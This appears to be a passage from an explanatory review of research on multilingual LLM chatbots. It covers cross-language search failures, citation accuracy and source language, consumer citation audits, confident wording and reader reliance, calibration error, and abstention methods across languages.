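An error classed as a search failure may still come from the model, because the model writes the query and chooses which results to open and which page to rely on. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate these choices from faults in the search engine.

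*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models with access to Google on 200 questions that require searching in several languages. To identify the town of Čelinac, for example, a model has to connect a church with a person. In the database behind the questions, the church has a name only in French and the person only in Serbian. Accuracy ranged from 34 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Because all ten used the same search engine, most of that difference must come from the models.

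Zeng and colleagues then traced the failed searches they could classify. In 66 percent, the model had not searched or opened a page in every language it needed. It tried some of the necessary languages but not all in 38 percent, switched to an unhelpful language in 22 percent, and stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English in only 6 percent. Failed searches alone can't prove that a missing language caused the failure, because successful searches may have skipped languages too.

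The low figure for English does not match the account of the Hindi errors, but the tasks were very different. The models had up to six hours for each *CocoonBench* question, and the key names had no usable English form. A chatbot answering a news question quickly may be more likely to use the first English page that seems to fit.

### Finding a document and understanding it

To separate search errors from reading errors, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, compared a model that has to find the documents with one that receives them. They used 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of documents. They kept the questions in English but translated the documents containing the evidence into 11 languages, from French to Yorùbá. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

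| Model | Search, English documents | Search, translated documents | Documents supplied, English | Documents supplied, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 33 | 12 | 90 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 15 | 95 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 39 | 18 | 94 | 89 |

Translating the documents lowered accuracy by 21 to 23 points when the models had to search for them, and by 5 to 13 points when the models were given them. For Qwen3.6, the difference between the two setups was largest in Yorùbá, where the model answered 7 percent of questions correctly with search and 94 percent with the documents supplied.

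This is good evidence that finding foreign-language documents is harder than understanding them. But even with the evidence supplied, the share of wrong answers roughly doubled or nearly tripled after translation. Translation mistakes may have contributed, though expert reviewers rated the translations above 4 out of 5 on average in every language.

Better queries recovered a little of the lost accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning to each query, the model's accuracy on the translated documents rose from 12 to 15 percent. Accuracy on the English documents rose by about as much, so the gap remained.

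With the same search program, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, reached 42 percent accuracy on the translated documents, higher than any of the three smaller models reached on the English ones. It still scored 22 points lower on the translated documents than on the English ones, so a better model raises accuracy without removing the language gap.

A Hindi speaker faces the reverse of the situation in these experiments, because they ask in Hindi and may need an English page. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) varied the languages of both the question and the passage, testing four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters in 48 languages. For low-resource languages, a passage in another language is often the only one available. Of the Khmer questions that had a useful passage in any language, 88 percent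 had none in Khmer.

On multiple-choice questions, the language of the passage made almost no difference. The model Aya got 47 percent right without a passage and 55 percent with a useful one, whether or not the passage was in the question's language. On open questions, the models were more likely to go wrong in writing the answer, which they often gave in the language of the passage instead of the user's. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected wording, so they probably missed some correct answers that used a synonym or a different spelling of a name.

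Unhelpful passages hurt accuracy much more than passages in another language did. On one set of open questions, Aya answered 71 percent correctly when given a single useful passage in another language, counting correct answers in any language. Adding three passages on the same topic that lacked the answer lowered accuracy to 47 or 48 percent, depending on the language of the added passages. With no passages, accuracy was 41 percent.

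A search can find the right page and still leave the model with a wrong answer if it also returns several similar pages. Adding results in more languages may not help. In *CroSearch-R1*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) warn that simply joining texts from different languages can fail to improve answers, and they train a model to search in several rounds instead.

### How the search view fits with the transfer view

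The two views rest on different kinds of questions. The BBC test covered events that no model could have learned about in training, so it could hardly detect facts that a model can recall in one language but not in another. ECLeKTic covered older facts and did not allow searching, so it could not detect search errors. Neither test shows which problem causes more errors in everyday use, where people ask about both old and new facts and the chatbot sometimes answers without searching.

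Search can make up for poor transfer between languages, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all ECLeKTic questions correctly when given the article. But a chatbot has to find the article first, and the problems that hinder transfer may also hinder search. If a model can't connect the Hebrew spelling of an Indian name with the Hindi one, it may fail both to recall the fact in Hebrew and to write a query that finds the Hindi page.

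## Whether citations support the answer, and in which language

A chatbot that finds a page usually links to it so that the reader can check the answer. The link is useful only if four things are true:

- The answer has a citation.
- The link opens the page.
- The page supports the statement.
- The user can read the page.

A citation can support an answer but be in a language the reader doesn't know. For example, a chatbot might tell a Twi speaker how doctors diagnose depression and link to a health agency's English page that confirms every word. A reader who knows only Twi can't check it. How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In the BBC news test, the two were only weakly linked.

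### Testing whether a source supports a statement

In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues set out a widely used standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement meets the standard if a reader could fairly say "according to this source" before repeating it. Like any test of faithfulness, the standard does not measure whether the source is right.

People can apply the standard by comparing the statement with its source. To save labour, researchers often use an entailment model, a program trained to predict whether one text follows from another. If a page gives a river's length as 760 kilometres, it follows that the river is longer than 700 kilometres, but not that it is the longest in the country. Researchers can also use an LLM judge to choose which of several documents best supports a statement.

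All of these checks are harder when the statement and the source are in different languages. Human readers have to be bilingual, and an entailment model has to work in both languages or rely on a translation. Entailment models, like LLM judges, may also score some languages more harshly than others.

*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) was the first study of attribution across languages. It covered five languages and found that a leading research system of the time often gave answers that its sources didn't support. Entailment models could accurately detect whether sources supported an answer, and so could Google's PaLM 2 after training on very few labelled examples.

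Good translation also helps people find the source of a claim that has no citation. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a search for the English scientific papers behind claims in German and French. Translating the claims into English with Llama 3 70B raised every measure of search quality by 3 to 7 points, but using the translation program NLLB instead slightly lowered the German scores. Someone still has to check whether the paper supports the claim.

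### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support an answer without having influenced it. A model may recall from training that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and then cite a page that confirms it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. An entailment test can't detect the unfaithfulness because it compares only the text of the answer with the text of the source.

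Van Dort and Heuss studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B cite a document. They asked it simple questions, each once with a short document that contained the answer and once with a document about something else. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation. Its citations depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. Changing the activity at that one word could make the model add or omit a citation, while changing it at the answer had less effect.

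The results suggest that the model decides whether to cite largely by using shortcuts such as matching names, in a process that runs alongside answer generation. Matching names was unusually reliable in this experiment because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A model may rely on it less when several documents mention the same name.

The experiment was entirely in English. If matching names matters as much as it seems to, a model will probably cite documents less often when they spell the name in another script.

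### How a document's language affects citation

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, measured what happens to a citation when only the language of the cited document changes. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 270 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each with a few English documents that annotators had collected.
2. OpenAI's o3 answered each question in a short paragraph, citing one document per sentence.
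3. Three LLM judges chose the document that best supported each sentence, and an entailment model checked whether the sentence followed from the cited document. The researchers kept the 792 statements that passed the entailment check and for which at least two judges had chosen the cited document.
4. They replaced the cited document with a translation into one of eight languages and left the others in English. The model under test then received the question, the documents and the statement, followed by an opening bracket. The citation counted as correct if the model's most likely next token was the number of the right document.

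To check the filtering, six English speakers in the United States rated 60 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Statements that had passed the filters averaged 4.15, and those that had failed averaged 2.49. Knowing English was enough for the main test because the filters compared the statements with the English documents.

The researchers define the gap for each language as:

gap = citation accuracy with the cited document in that language − citation accuracy with it in English

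The table shows the percentage of the time that six open models cited the right document. For Llama 3.3 70B and Swahili, the gap is 67.3 − 85.9 = −18.6 points.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 30.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
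| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 |

Every model did best when the cited document was in English. Average scores were about 8 points lower for Spanish documents, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. Qwen3 14B scored 28 points lower in Swahili, although its developer lists the language as supported. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so unfamiliar spellings of names can't be the main reason for its large drop.

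A preference for English sources, which is how Ki and colleagues interpret the gap, explains only part of it. In a follow-up test, they translated all the documents into the same language, which removed competition from English documents. Llama 3.3 70B then cited the right Swahili document 76.3 percent of the time, closing about half of the gap with its English score. The other half probably reflects difficulty in matching an English statement to a Swahili document. For Qwen3 8B, removing the competition recovered only 9 of the 32 points.

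Smaller models also seem to have lost points by not producing a valid document number. When the researchers allowed only valid numbers, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 30 to 62 percent for Swahili and from 63 to 81 percent for English, so the gap between the two languages narrowed from 32 to 19 points. But Llama 3.3 70B's English score fell from 86 to 51 percent under the same restriction. Removing invalid options can't turn a correct first choice into a wrong one, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

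The size of the gap also depends on the translation. In the main test, which used documents translated by Google Translate, Llama 3.3 70B scored 67 percent for both Swahili and Arabic. With translations by TowerInstruct, a smaller specialised model, it scored 50 percent for Swahili and 21 percent for Arabic. Picking at random from the three or four documents supplied with a typical question would score higher than 21 percent. Ki and colleagues argue that translation doesn't cause the gap, because models cited the better-translated documents in a language no more accurately than the worse ones. The gap appeared with both translation programs, but the results differed so much that its true size is uncertain.

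The models also relied less on the content of foreign-language documents. The researchers removed parts of the documents to find the sentence that most influenced each statement. That sentence came from the cited document more often when the cited document was in English.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Llama 3.3 70B wrote reports answering English questions from documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When all the documents were translated into English, its citations fully supported 34 percent of the sentences that needed support. That share fell to 28 percent when the Chinese documents were left untranslated, 23 percent when the Russian ones were, and 13 percent when the Persian ones were. An automatic grader scored the reports, and it may have been worse at recognising support in Persian. Even with everything in English, about two thirds of the sentences that needed support lacked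 full support, which is a bigger problem than the drop for Chinese or Russian.

### Questions in other languages and irrelevant documents

Those results are for English questions. Ki and colleagues also translated the questions into the other eight languages, had o3 answer in the same language, and varied the documents' languages again. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the language of the question and the others were in English. Models therefore tend to favour sources in the user's language, even when it isn't English.

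The effect is small in some of the larger models. On Swahili questions, Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 88 to 90 percent of the time, whatever the languages of the documents. The effect was larger on a second set of questions, which people wrote in each language with matching documents. On these, the same model cited the right document 81 percent of the time when the document was in Bengali, like the question, and 66 percent when it was in English. The English documents were machine translations, which may have made the model less likely to cite them.

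The researchers then tested whether a document's language can outweigh its relevance when a model chooses what to cite. For each of 231 English questions, they supplied one document that contained the answer and one on a related topic that did not. One question was about the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia. A Korean passage gave the length as 760 kilometres, but the model cited an English passage about the rivers that form the Omo.

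With both documents in English, Llama 3.3 70B cited the right one 97.4 percent of the time. When only the relevant document was in another language, its accuracy ranged from 92.6 percent for Spanish to 96.1 percent for Swahili, where the drop was a difference of three questions. Qwen3 8B fell much further for Swahili, from 83.1 to 71.0 percent. Accuracy dropped in 41 of the 48 combinations, but Ki and colleagues' claim that models frequently cite irrelevant English documents fits the weaker models much better than the strongest ones.

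### Citations after a long search

In these tests, the model was always given the right document. A research agent, which searches repeatedly before answering, has to find it first. Lu and colleagues recorded what four agents cited in Cross-Lingual BrowseComp-Plus (June 2026), their benchmark of English questions with translated evidence. Its multilingual version divides the 5,040 evidence documents evenly among English and 11 other languages.

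Citation precision is the share of citations that point to a document containing the needed evidence. The table compares the original English documents with the multilingual version.

| Model | Answers with a citation, English (%) | Answers with a citation, multilingual (%) | Citation precision, English (%) | Citation precision, multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 32 | 66 | 46 |
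| GPT-OSS 120B | 61 | 44 | 51 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 41 | 25 | 72 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 | 80 | 86 | 80 |

GPT-OSS 120B's precision fell the most, from 50.9 to 24.3 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most accurate of the four, lost only 6 points, but it lost 15 in the version where all the evidence for a question is in one language.

Lu and colleagues then looked at the answers in which an agent cited sources but none of the needed documents. They sorted these errors into two types. In a "mapping failure", the search had returned at least one needed document, but the agent cited others. In the other type, the search returned none of the needed documents, and the agent cited English pages that seemed on-topic. The table shows the counts for GPT-OSS 120B. The counts in the first row are calculated from the published percentages.

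| | English evidence | Multilingual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with citations | about 503 | about 364 |
| No needed document found | 129 | 168 |
| Mapping failure | 97 | 104 |

Failed searches were the more common error, making up 57 percent of errors with English evidence and 62 percent with multilingual evidence. Mapping failures therefore made up a smaller share of errors with multilingual evidence. But the agent also gave fewer answers with citations, and mapping failures rose from about 19 to 29 percent of those answers. The agent was therefore worse with multilingual evidence both at finding evidence and at citing what it had found.

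The benchmark's design may exaggerate the problem. The misleading documents stayed in English while most of the evidence was in other languages, so any tendency to favour English pages led the agents to the wrong ones. On the open web, an English page might support the answer equally well. The researchers also ran each test only once. Because all the questions were in English, the results don't show how well agents cite sources for people who ask in Yorùbá or Korean.

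### Missing sources in consumer products

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, audited the citations in three free products (ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview) in June and July 2026. They asked 20 questions about mental health in English. They also asked three of these questions in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi. Those three questions covered how doctors diagnose depression, where to get help with suicidal thoughts, and which sources of information to trust. Annotators put each question to each product ten times, five of them with a request to list sources, and recorded every link, for a total of 15,942 citations in 1,140 answers.

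On the three questions asked in every language, English answers cited an average of 12.3 sources, compared with 9.2 for the other languages, which ranged from 11.2 in Spanish to 7.1 in Twi. Perplexity cited about 9 or 10 sources in every language, but ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi. ChatGPT gave no sources in 33 percent of its Twi answers and 23 percent of its Japanese ones, and Google's AI Overview gave none in 30 percent of its Hindi answers.

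Each of those percentages comes from 30 answers to three questions, so they are imprecise. Differences between annotators may also have affected them, since leaving out one annotator's work lowers ChatGPT's overall share of answers without citations from 14.5 to 8.2 percent. But annotators had instructions to repeat a question up to five times if it produced no sources, so people who ask only once may get answers without sources more often than the audit suggests.

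As with the Spanish election answers, missing sources may mean that the model never searched. Nguyen and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.4 mini through OpenAI's developer interface. It searched the web for only half of the prompts, and when it didn't search, it gave full answers but cited nothing. For English questions, it searched 19 percent of the time when not asked for sources and 99 percent of the time when asked. The published totals imply rates of about 4 and 77 percent for the other languages. Language may not explain the whole difference, because the English set included 17 extra questions.

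Asking for sources made less difference in the three consumer products, where it raised the average number of citations in English from 16.6 to 19.9. ChatGPT's free version may use a different model.

The audit checked only whether the web addresses were well formed and what type each source was, such as government or commercial. It did not test whether the links worked or whether the pages supported the answers. Annotators noticed some plainly irrelevant links. An answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen pages from the Mayo Clinic. A Hindi answer about diagnosing depression linked to Broadway tickets for *Hamilton* as well as to pages on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Errors like these are easier to spot than a citation to a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim.

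### Whether users can read the sources

Nguyen and colleagues used web addresses to estimate how many sources suited the language of the question. They counted a source if its domain belonged to a country associated with the language, such as .jp for Japanese, or if its address showed the language in another way, such as by containing "/spanish/".

| Language | National domain (%) | National domain or other sign of the language (%) |
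|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| Ukrainian | 31.1 | 42.6 |
| Twi | 2.5 | 37.6 |
| Hindi | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| Nepali | 3.9 | 24.9 |

In every language except Japanese, more than half of the citations had web addresses that showed no sign of the user's language. This method is rough, since many websites in Ghana are in English and a page can be in Hindi without its address showing it. A page in the right language may also be meant for another country. Many Spanish answers linked to Spanish pages on US government sites, which someone in Colombia could read but might find less useful. All the annotators were in the United States, which may have made such links more common.

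A chatbot can't support its answers with pages that don't exist or that its search can't find. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the share of suitable sources depended on how much authoritative material was available in each language. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026), Google returned no results for 55 percent of Basque medical queries and 31 percent of Kazakh ones, but returned results for every English and Spanish query. A search service from Cohere returned no results for only 18 percent of the Basque queries, so some of the shortage may be due to the search engine rather than a lack of pages.

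### Whether answers in different languages cite the same sources

Choi, George and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, measured how much a model's choice of sources changes with the language. They put 400 questions in English and eight other languages to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With each question, they supplied a fixed set of passages from one English web search, machine-translated into the language of the question. They compared the sources cited in two languages using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources cited in both divided by the number cited in at least one.

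If the English answer cites passages 1 and 2 and the Hindi answer cites passages 2 and 3, the overlap is one third. The average overlap with English was between 77 and 79 percent for each of the eight languages.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because each question had only 2.7 passages on average. A model that picked two out of three passages at random in each language would have an expected overlap of 56 percent, and one that always cited every passage would have an overlap of 100 percent. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to language, because a model can cite different sources when it answers the same English question twice. Choi and colleagues found that changes in the choice of sources depended more on the model and its reasoning settings than on the language.

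They also estimated how often the models cited useful passages, counting a passage as useful if it contained a known correct answer. About 78 to 79 percent of citations were useful by this measure, with little difference between languages. But a passage can contain "Paris" without supporting a statement about Paris, and the researchers did not have people check for support.

These stable results are compatible with the gaps that Ki and colleagues found. In the test by Choi and colleagues, all the passages were in the language of the question, so the models never had to choose between an English source and one in another language. The models were also much stronger than those Ki and colleagues tested.

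With live search, the overlap would probably be lower, because Japanese and English queries return different pages. Low overlap could even be good for users if the cited pages support the answer, since someone who asks in Japanese can check Japanese pages more easily than English ones.

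## How confidently wrong answers are worded, and how far readers trust them

A reader who can't check the sources has to judge an answer by how it sounds, and a wrong date doesn't make a sentence less fluent. Answers can also be nearly as fluent in languages where they are less accurate. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had people rate the fluency of answers that GPT-5 mini wrote in seven languages. Average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, with Hindi at 4.2 and English at 4.4. In the BBC news test, chatbots were 12 points less accurate in Hindi than in English.

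### Three kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean three different things:

- An internal probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words it writes, or to the option it picks in a multiple-choice test. Users normally don't see it.
- A stated percentage, such as "73% sure", is text that the model writes when someone asks how confident it is.
- A phrase such as "I think" or "certainly" expresses confidence in ordinary language.

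Terranova and colleagues compared three measures of a model's confidence (its internal probabilities, the phrases it uses and the percentages it states) in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Internal probabilities matched the models' actual accuracy best, followed by phrases and then stated percentages.

Internal probabilities lost this advantage when models had to write an answer instead of choosing an option. The researchers suggest that the probabilities then reflect how fluent the text is. If a model assigns high probability to every word in "She was born in Kraków in" and low probability to the year that follows, the average over the whole sentence can still be high.

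### Confident wording in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often confident phrases accompany wrong answers. They put the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Model answers rarely include expressions of certainty or doubt unprompted, so each prompt included ten sample answers, five with confident phrases and five with doubtful ones. Three people per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. For example, "I am 100% sure" counted as confident and "I think" as a hedge.

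The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column comes from a separate experiment on readers.

| Language | Wrong, all answers (%) | Wrong, confidently worded answers (%) | Readers who relied on confident wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 | 11 | 66 |
| French | 24 | 16 | 55 |
| German | 22 | 15 | 62 |
| Japanese | 23 | 15 | 79 |
| Mandarin | 24 | 18 | not tested |

GPT-4o's confident wording was some guide to accuracy. Its error rate was lower for confident answers than for all answers, by about two fifths in English but only a quarter in Mandarin. The extra confident errors outside English therefore come partly from lower accuracy and partly from less informative wording. Llama 3.1 8B's confident wording was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. In French, 63 percent of its confident answers were wrong, the same share as for all its answers.

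GPT-4o also used confident phrases in 42 percent of English answers, 53 percent of German ones and 80 percent of Mandarin ones. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives about 5 confident errors per 100 answers in English, 8 in German and 14 in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59 percent of the phrases were hedges, so the same calculation gives at most about 6. These differences broadly match linguists' findings that Japanese speakers hedge more and that German and Mandarin speakers use more emphatic phrasing.

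### How readers decide whether to rely on an answer

For the experiment on readers, Rathi and colleagues recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions (such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?") in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, they read only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", without the answer, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They probably didn't know the answers, so they had to decide mostly from the wording.

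People relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether its wording was hedged or confident. The researchers think Japanese speakers discount hedges because hedges are so common in the language, but that can't explain why participants also relied more on confident phrases in Japanese. A hedge protects readers only if it makes them check the answer, so a chatbot that hedges more in Japanese doesn't necessarily make its users safer.

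Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk to readers by multiplying the error rate of confident answers by the share of readers who relied on those answers. For GPT-4o, this gives 12 percent in Japanese and 7 percent in English. The estimate covers only confidently worded answers, which are less common in Japanese than in Mandarin or German, and leaves out wrong answers that readers accept despite a hedge. It therefore doesn't show whether Japanese users are misled more often overall.

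An earlier study suggests that the greatest risk comes from answers that express neither confidence nor doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in English with 25 people. About 90 percent relied on confidently worded answers, and about as many relied on plain statements such as "The answer is…". When an answer was hedged, about 90 percent chose to look it up instead. Among the 2023 models tested, 47 percent of confidently worded answers were wrong.

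The researchers traced part of the problem to training. Developers adjust models to produce answers that human raters prefer, and the raters in the datasets they examined tended to give lower ratings to answers that expressed doubt. In another version of the task, new participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. Five confident errors among the first 20 questions also lowered their scores on the later questions, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then.

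Readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked 7 to 10 people per language to give a probability range for each of 80 phrases, and the average range was 22 to 29 points wide. Japanese readers gave the most confident phrases lower probabilities than readers of the other six languages, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the least confident phrases higher probabilities than most.

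Judging how sure an AI sounds is a different task from deciding whether to trust it, which may explain why the Japanese readings seem to conflict with the greater reliance on confident Japanese phrases in the bilingual test. The phrases also weren't translations of one another, so GPT-5 mini may have written weaker ones in Japanese. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a very confident phrase a minimum below 40 percent or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60 percent. This removed three of the ten Hindi readers, and perhaps some real differences in how people read the phrases.

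### Calculating calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

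Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and the same 100 in Hindi, and expresses the same confidence in both languages:

| Confidence | Answers in each language | Right in English | Right in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 16 (40%) |

In English, ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. In Hindi, it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points. Answers marked "90% sure" are correct 90% of the time in English and 75% of the time in Hindi.

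Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found a milder version of this pattern in 25 open models that choose among fixed options and give each a probability. Across 13 other languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. If a developer set a confidence cut-off so that 95 percent of accepted answers were right in English, only 90 percent would be right in Tamil, which is twice the error rate.

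Poorly calibrated models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models in over 100 languages. On academic questions, Llama 3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6 points in English and an average of 23.1 in 14 other languages, where it tended to be underconfident. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of these languages, including English.

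A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model's answers are accurate. Among the 14 other languages, Llama 3 had its lowest ECE in Yorùbá, at 8.2 points, but it got only 27 percent of the Yorùbá questions right, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that guessed every time and reported 25 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though it would be wrong about 75 percent of the time.

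Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the Hindi example, a developer could relabel "90% sure" as "75% sure" and "60%" as "40%". ECE would fall to zero, but the confidence scores still wouldn't show which 15 of the 60 most confident answers were wrong.

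### Abstention in African languages

A model that can separate its right answers from its wrong ones can decline doubtful questions or pass them to a person. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested how well this would work in 16 African languages, using professionally translated multiple-choice questions. Across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers using the models' internal probabilities averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

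Grimbly then calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer if it skipped the ones it was least sure of and kept its error rate no higher than in English. The result was 7.6 percent. It would have been 51 percent, with the same low accuracy, if the models' confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Relabelling the confidence scores, as in the Hindi example, reduced ECE from 43 to about 5 points but left the 7.6 percent share unchanged.

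Models' confidence may be less reliable in African languages, or the questions may just be harder for them there, since confidence is also a poor guide on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC fell to 0.54. When Grimbly chose a harder set of English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap almost vanished. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54 to 91 percent of the gap remained. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages at nearly every level of difficulty, so Grimbly concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, the model's confidence is a less reliable guide for someone using it in Wolof.

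Asking the model how sure it was did not improve calibration. In the African languages, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 56 points, compared with 43 for its internal probabilities on the same questions. In English, the two errors were about equal.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the model. A model normally calculates the probability of each answer from its last layer's output alone. The researchers applied the same calculation to every earlier layer's output and recorded the resulting probability of the answer the model eventually chose.

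In English, calibration improved layer by layer through the last layer. In most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. The researchers suspect that training mostly in English has shaped the last layer to suit English output, but they didn't test this by changing the training.

The LACE method uses questions with known answers to find, for each language, the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, and then averages those layers' probabilities. On academic questions, it reduced Llama 3's ECE from 22 to 6 points and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Aya, ECE fell from 24 to 11 points, but AUROC stayed at 0.68.

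The benefit was smaller when Llama 3 wrote short factual answers. Its average ECE fell only from 26 to 21 points outside English and rose from 16 to 18 in English. LACE also needs access to the model's internals and an answer key in every language, and answer keys may be hard to get for languages with few tests.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, avoid the need for an answer key in every language. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether its answers to French questions were right, then used it on other languages. With Qwen3 8B, the classifier worked almost as well in Spanish as in French, with an AUROC of about 0.82, but reached only 0.73 in Polish. All six languages they tested have plenty of text available, so it is unclear how well the method would work for Yorùbá.

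### Abstaining when languages disagree

Another approach treats agreement between languages as a sign that an answer is right. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A translation program puts the question into six other languages.
2. The model answers each version separately.
3. The program translates the answers back, and the system picks the one most similar to the rest.
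4. If the answers are too different from one another, the system abstains.

Duwal tested it on small open models, with 200 questions in each of six languages. The best score rose from 25 to 42 percent in Bengali and from 62 to 72 percent in English, but fell from 39 to 29 percent in Yorùbá, possibly because of poor translation.

These figures can rise even if the models give no more right answers, because the score without the system is plain accuracy, while the score with it also rewards abstaining from wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right and abstains from 50 of the 75 it would get wrong. It has made the right decision on 75 questions and answered 50 of the 100, so its score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 percent. The user still gets 25 right answers, but 25 wrong ones instead of 75. Duwal also seems to have used the same questions to choose the cut-off for abstaining and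 to calculate the final scores, which probably makes the results better than they would be on new questions.

In *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the model reviews its own answer. It writes feedback three times in each of several languages, each time judging whether the answer is right. The system then estimates whether the feedback is influential enough to use, and takes a majority vote. This step matters because the feedback can be wrong. In one example, the model rejected a correct answer about collective security when reviewing it in Chinese.

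With GPT-4o, the system chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 73.8 percent of academic questions in eight languages, compared with 72.5 percent for an earlier method that used all the feedback. These scores are hard to interpret because a model that never abstained would get a score equal to its accuracy. In Chinese the system scored 76.5 percent, while in the study by Rathi and colleagues GPT-4o answered 76 percent of similar Mandarin questions correctly without abstaining at all. The two studies used different samples of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the system has a small benefit at best.

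A model can give the same wrong answer in every language, which is the main weakness of checking its answers in one language against those in another. If it learned Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature, it may give that deadline in Spanish, Hindi and German as well, and Duwal's system would treat the agreement as high confidence.

This weakness may grow as models improve. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues found in *What if I ask in alia lingua?* that a model's answers become more consistent across languages as it gets larger and more capable. They also found that a model agrees with itself across languages more than with other models in the same language. Asking a different model may therefore be a more independent check than asking the same model in another language.

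Checking for agreement across languages can also lead a system to reject a right answer. If a model gives the correct date of the Sarwadharma inscription only when asked in Indonesian, wrong guesses in six other languages could outvote that date or make the system abstain.

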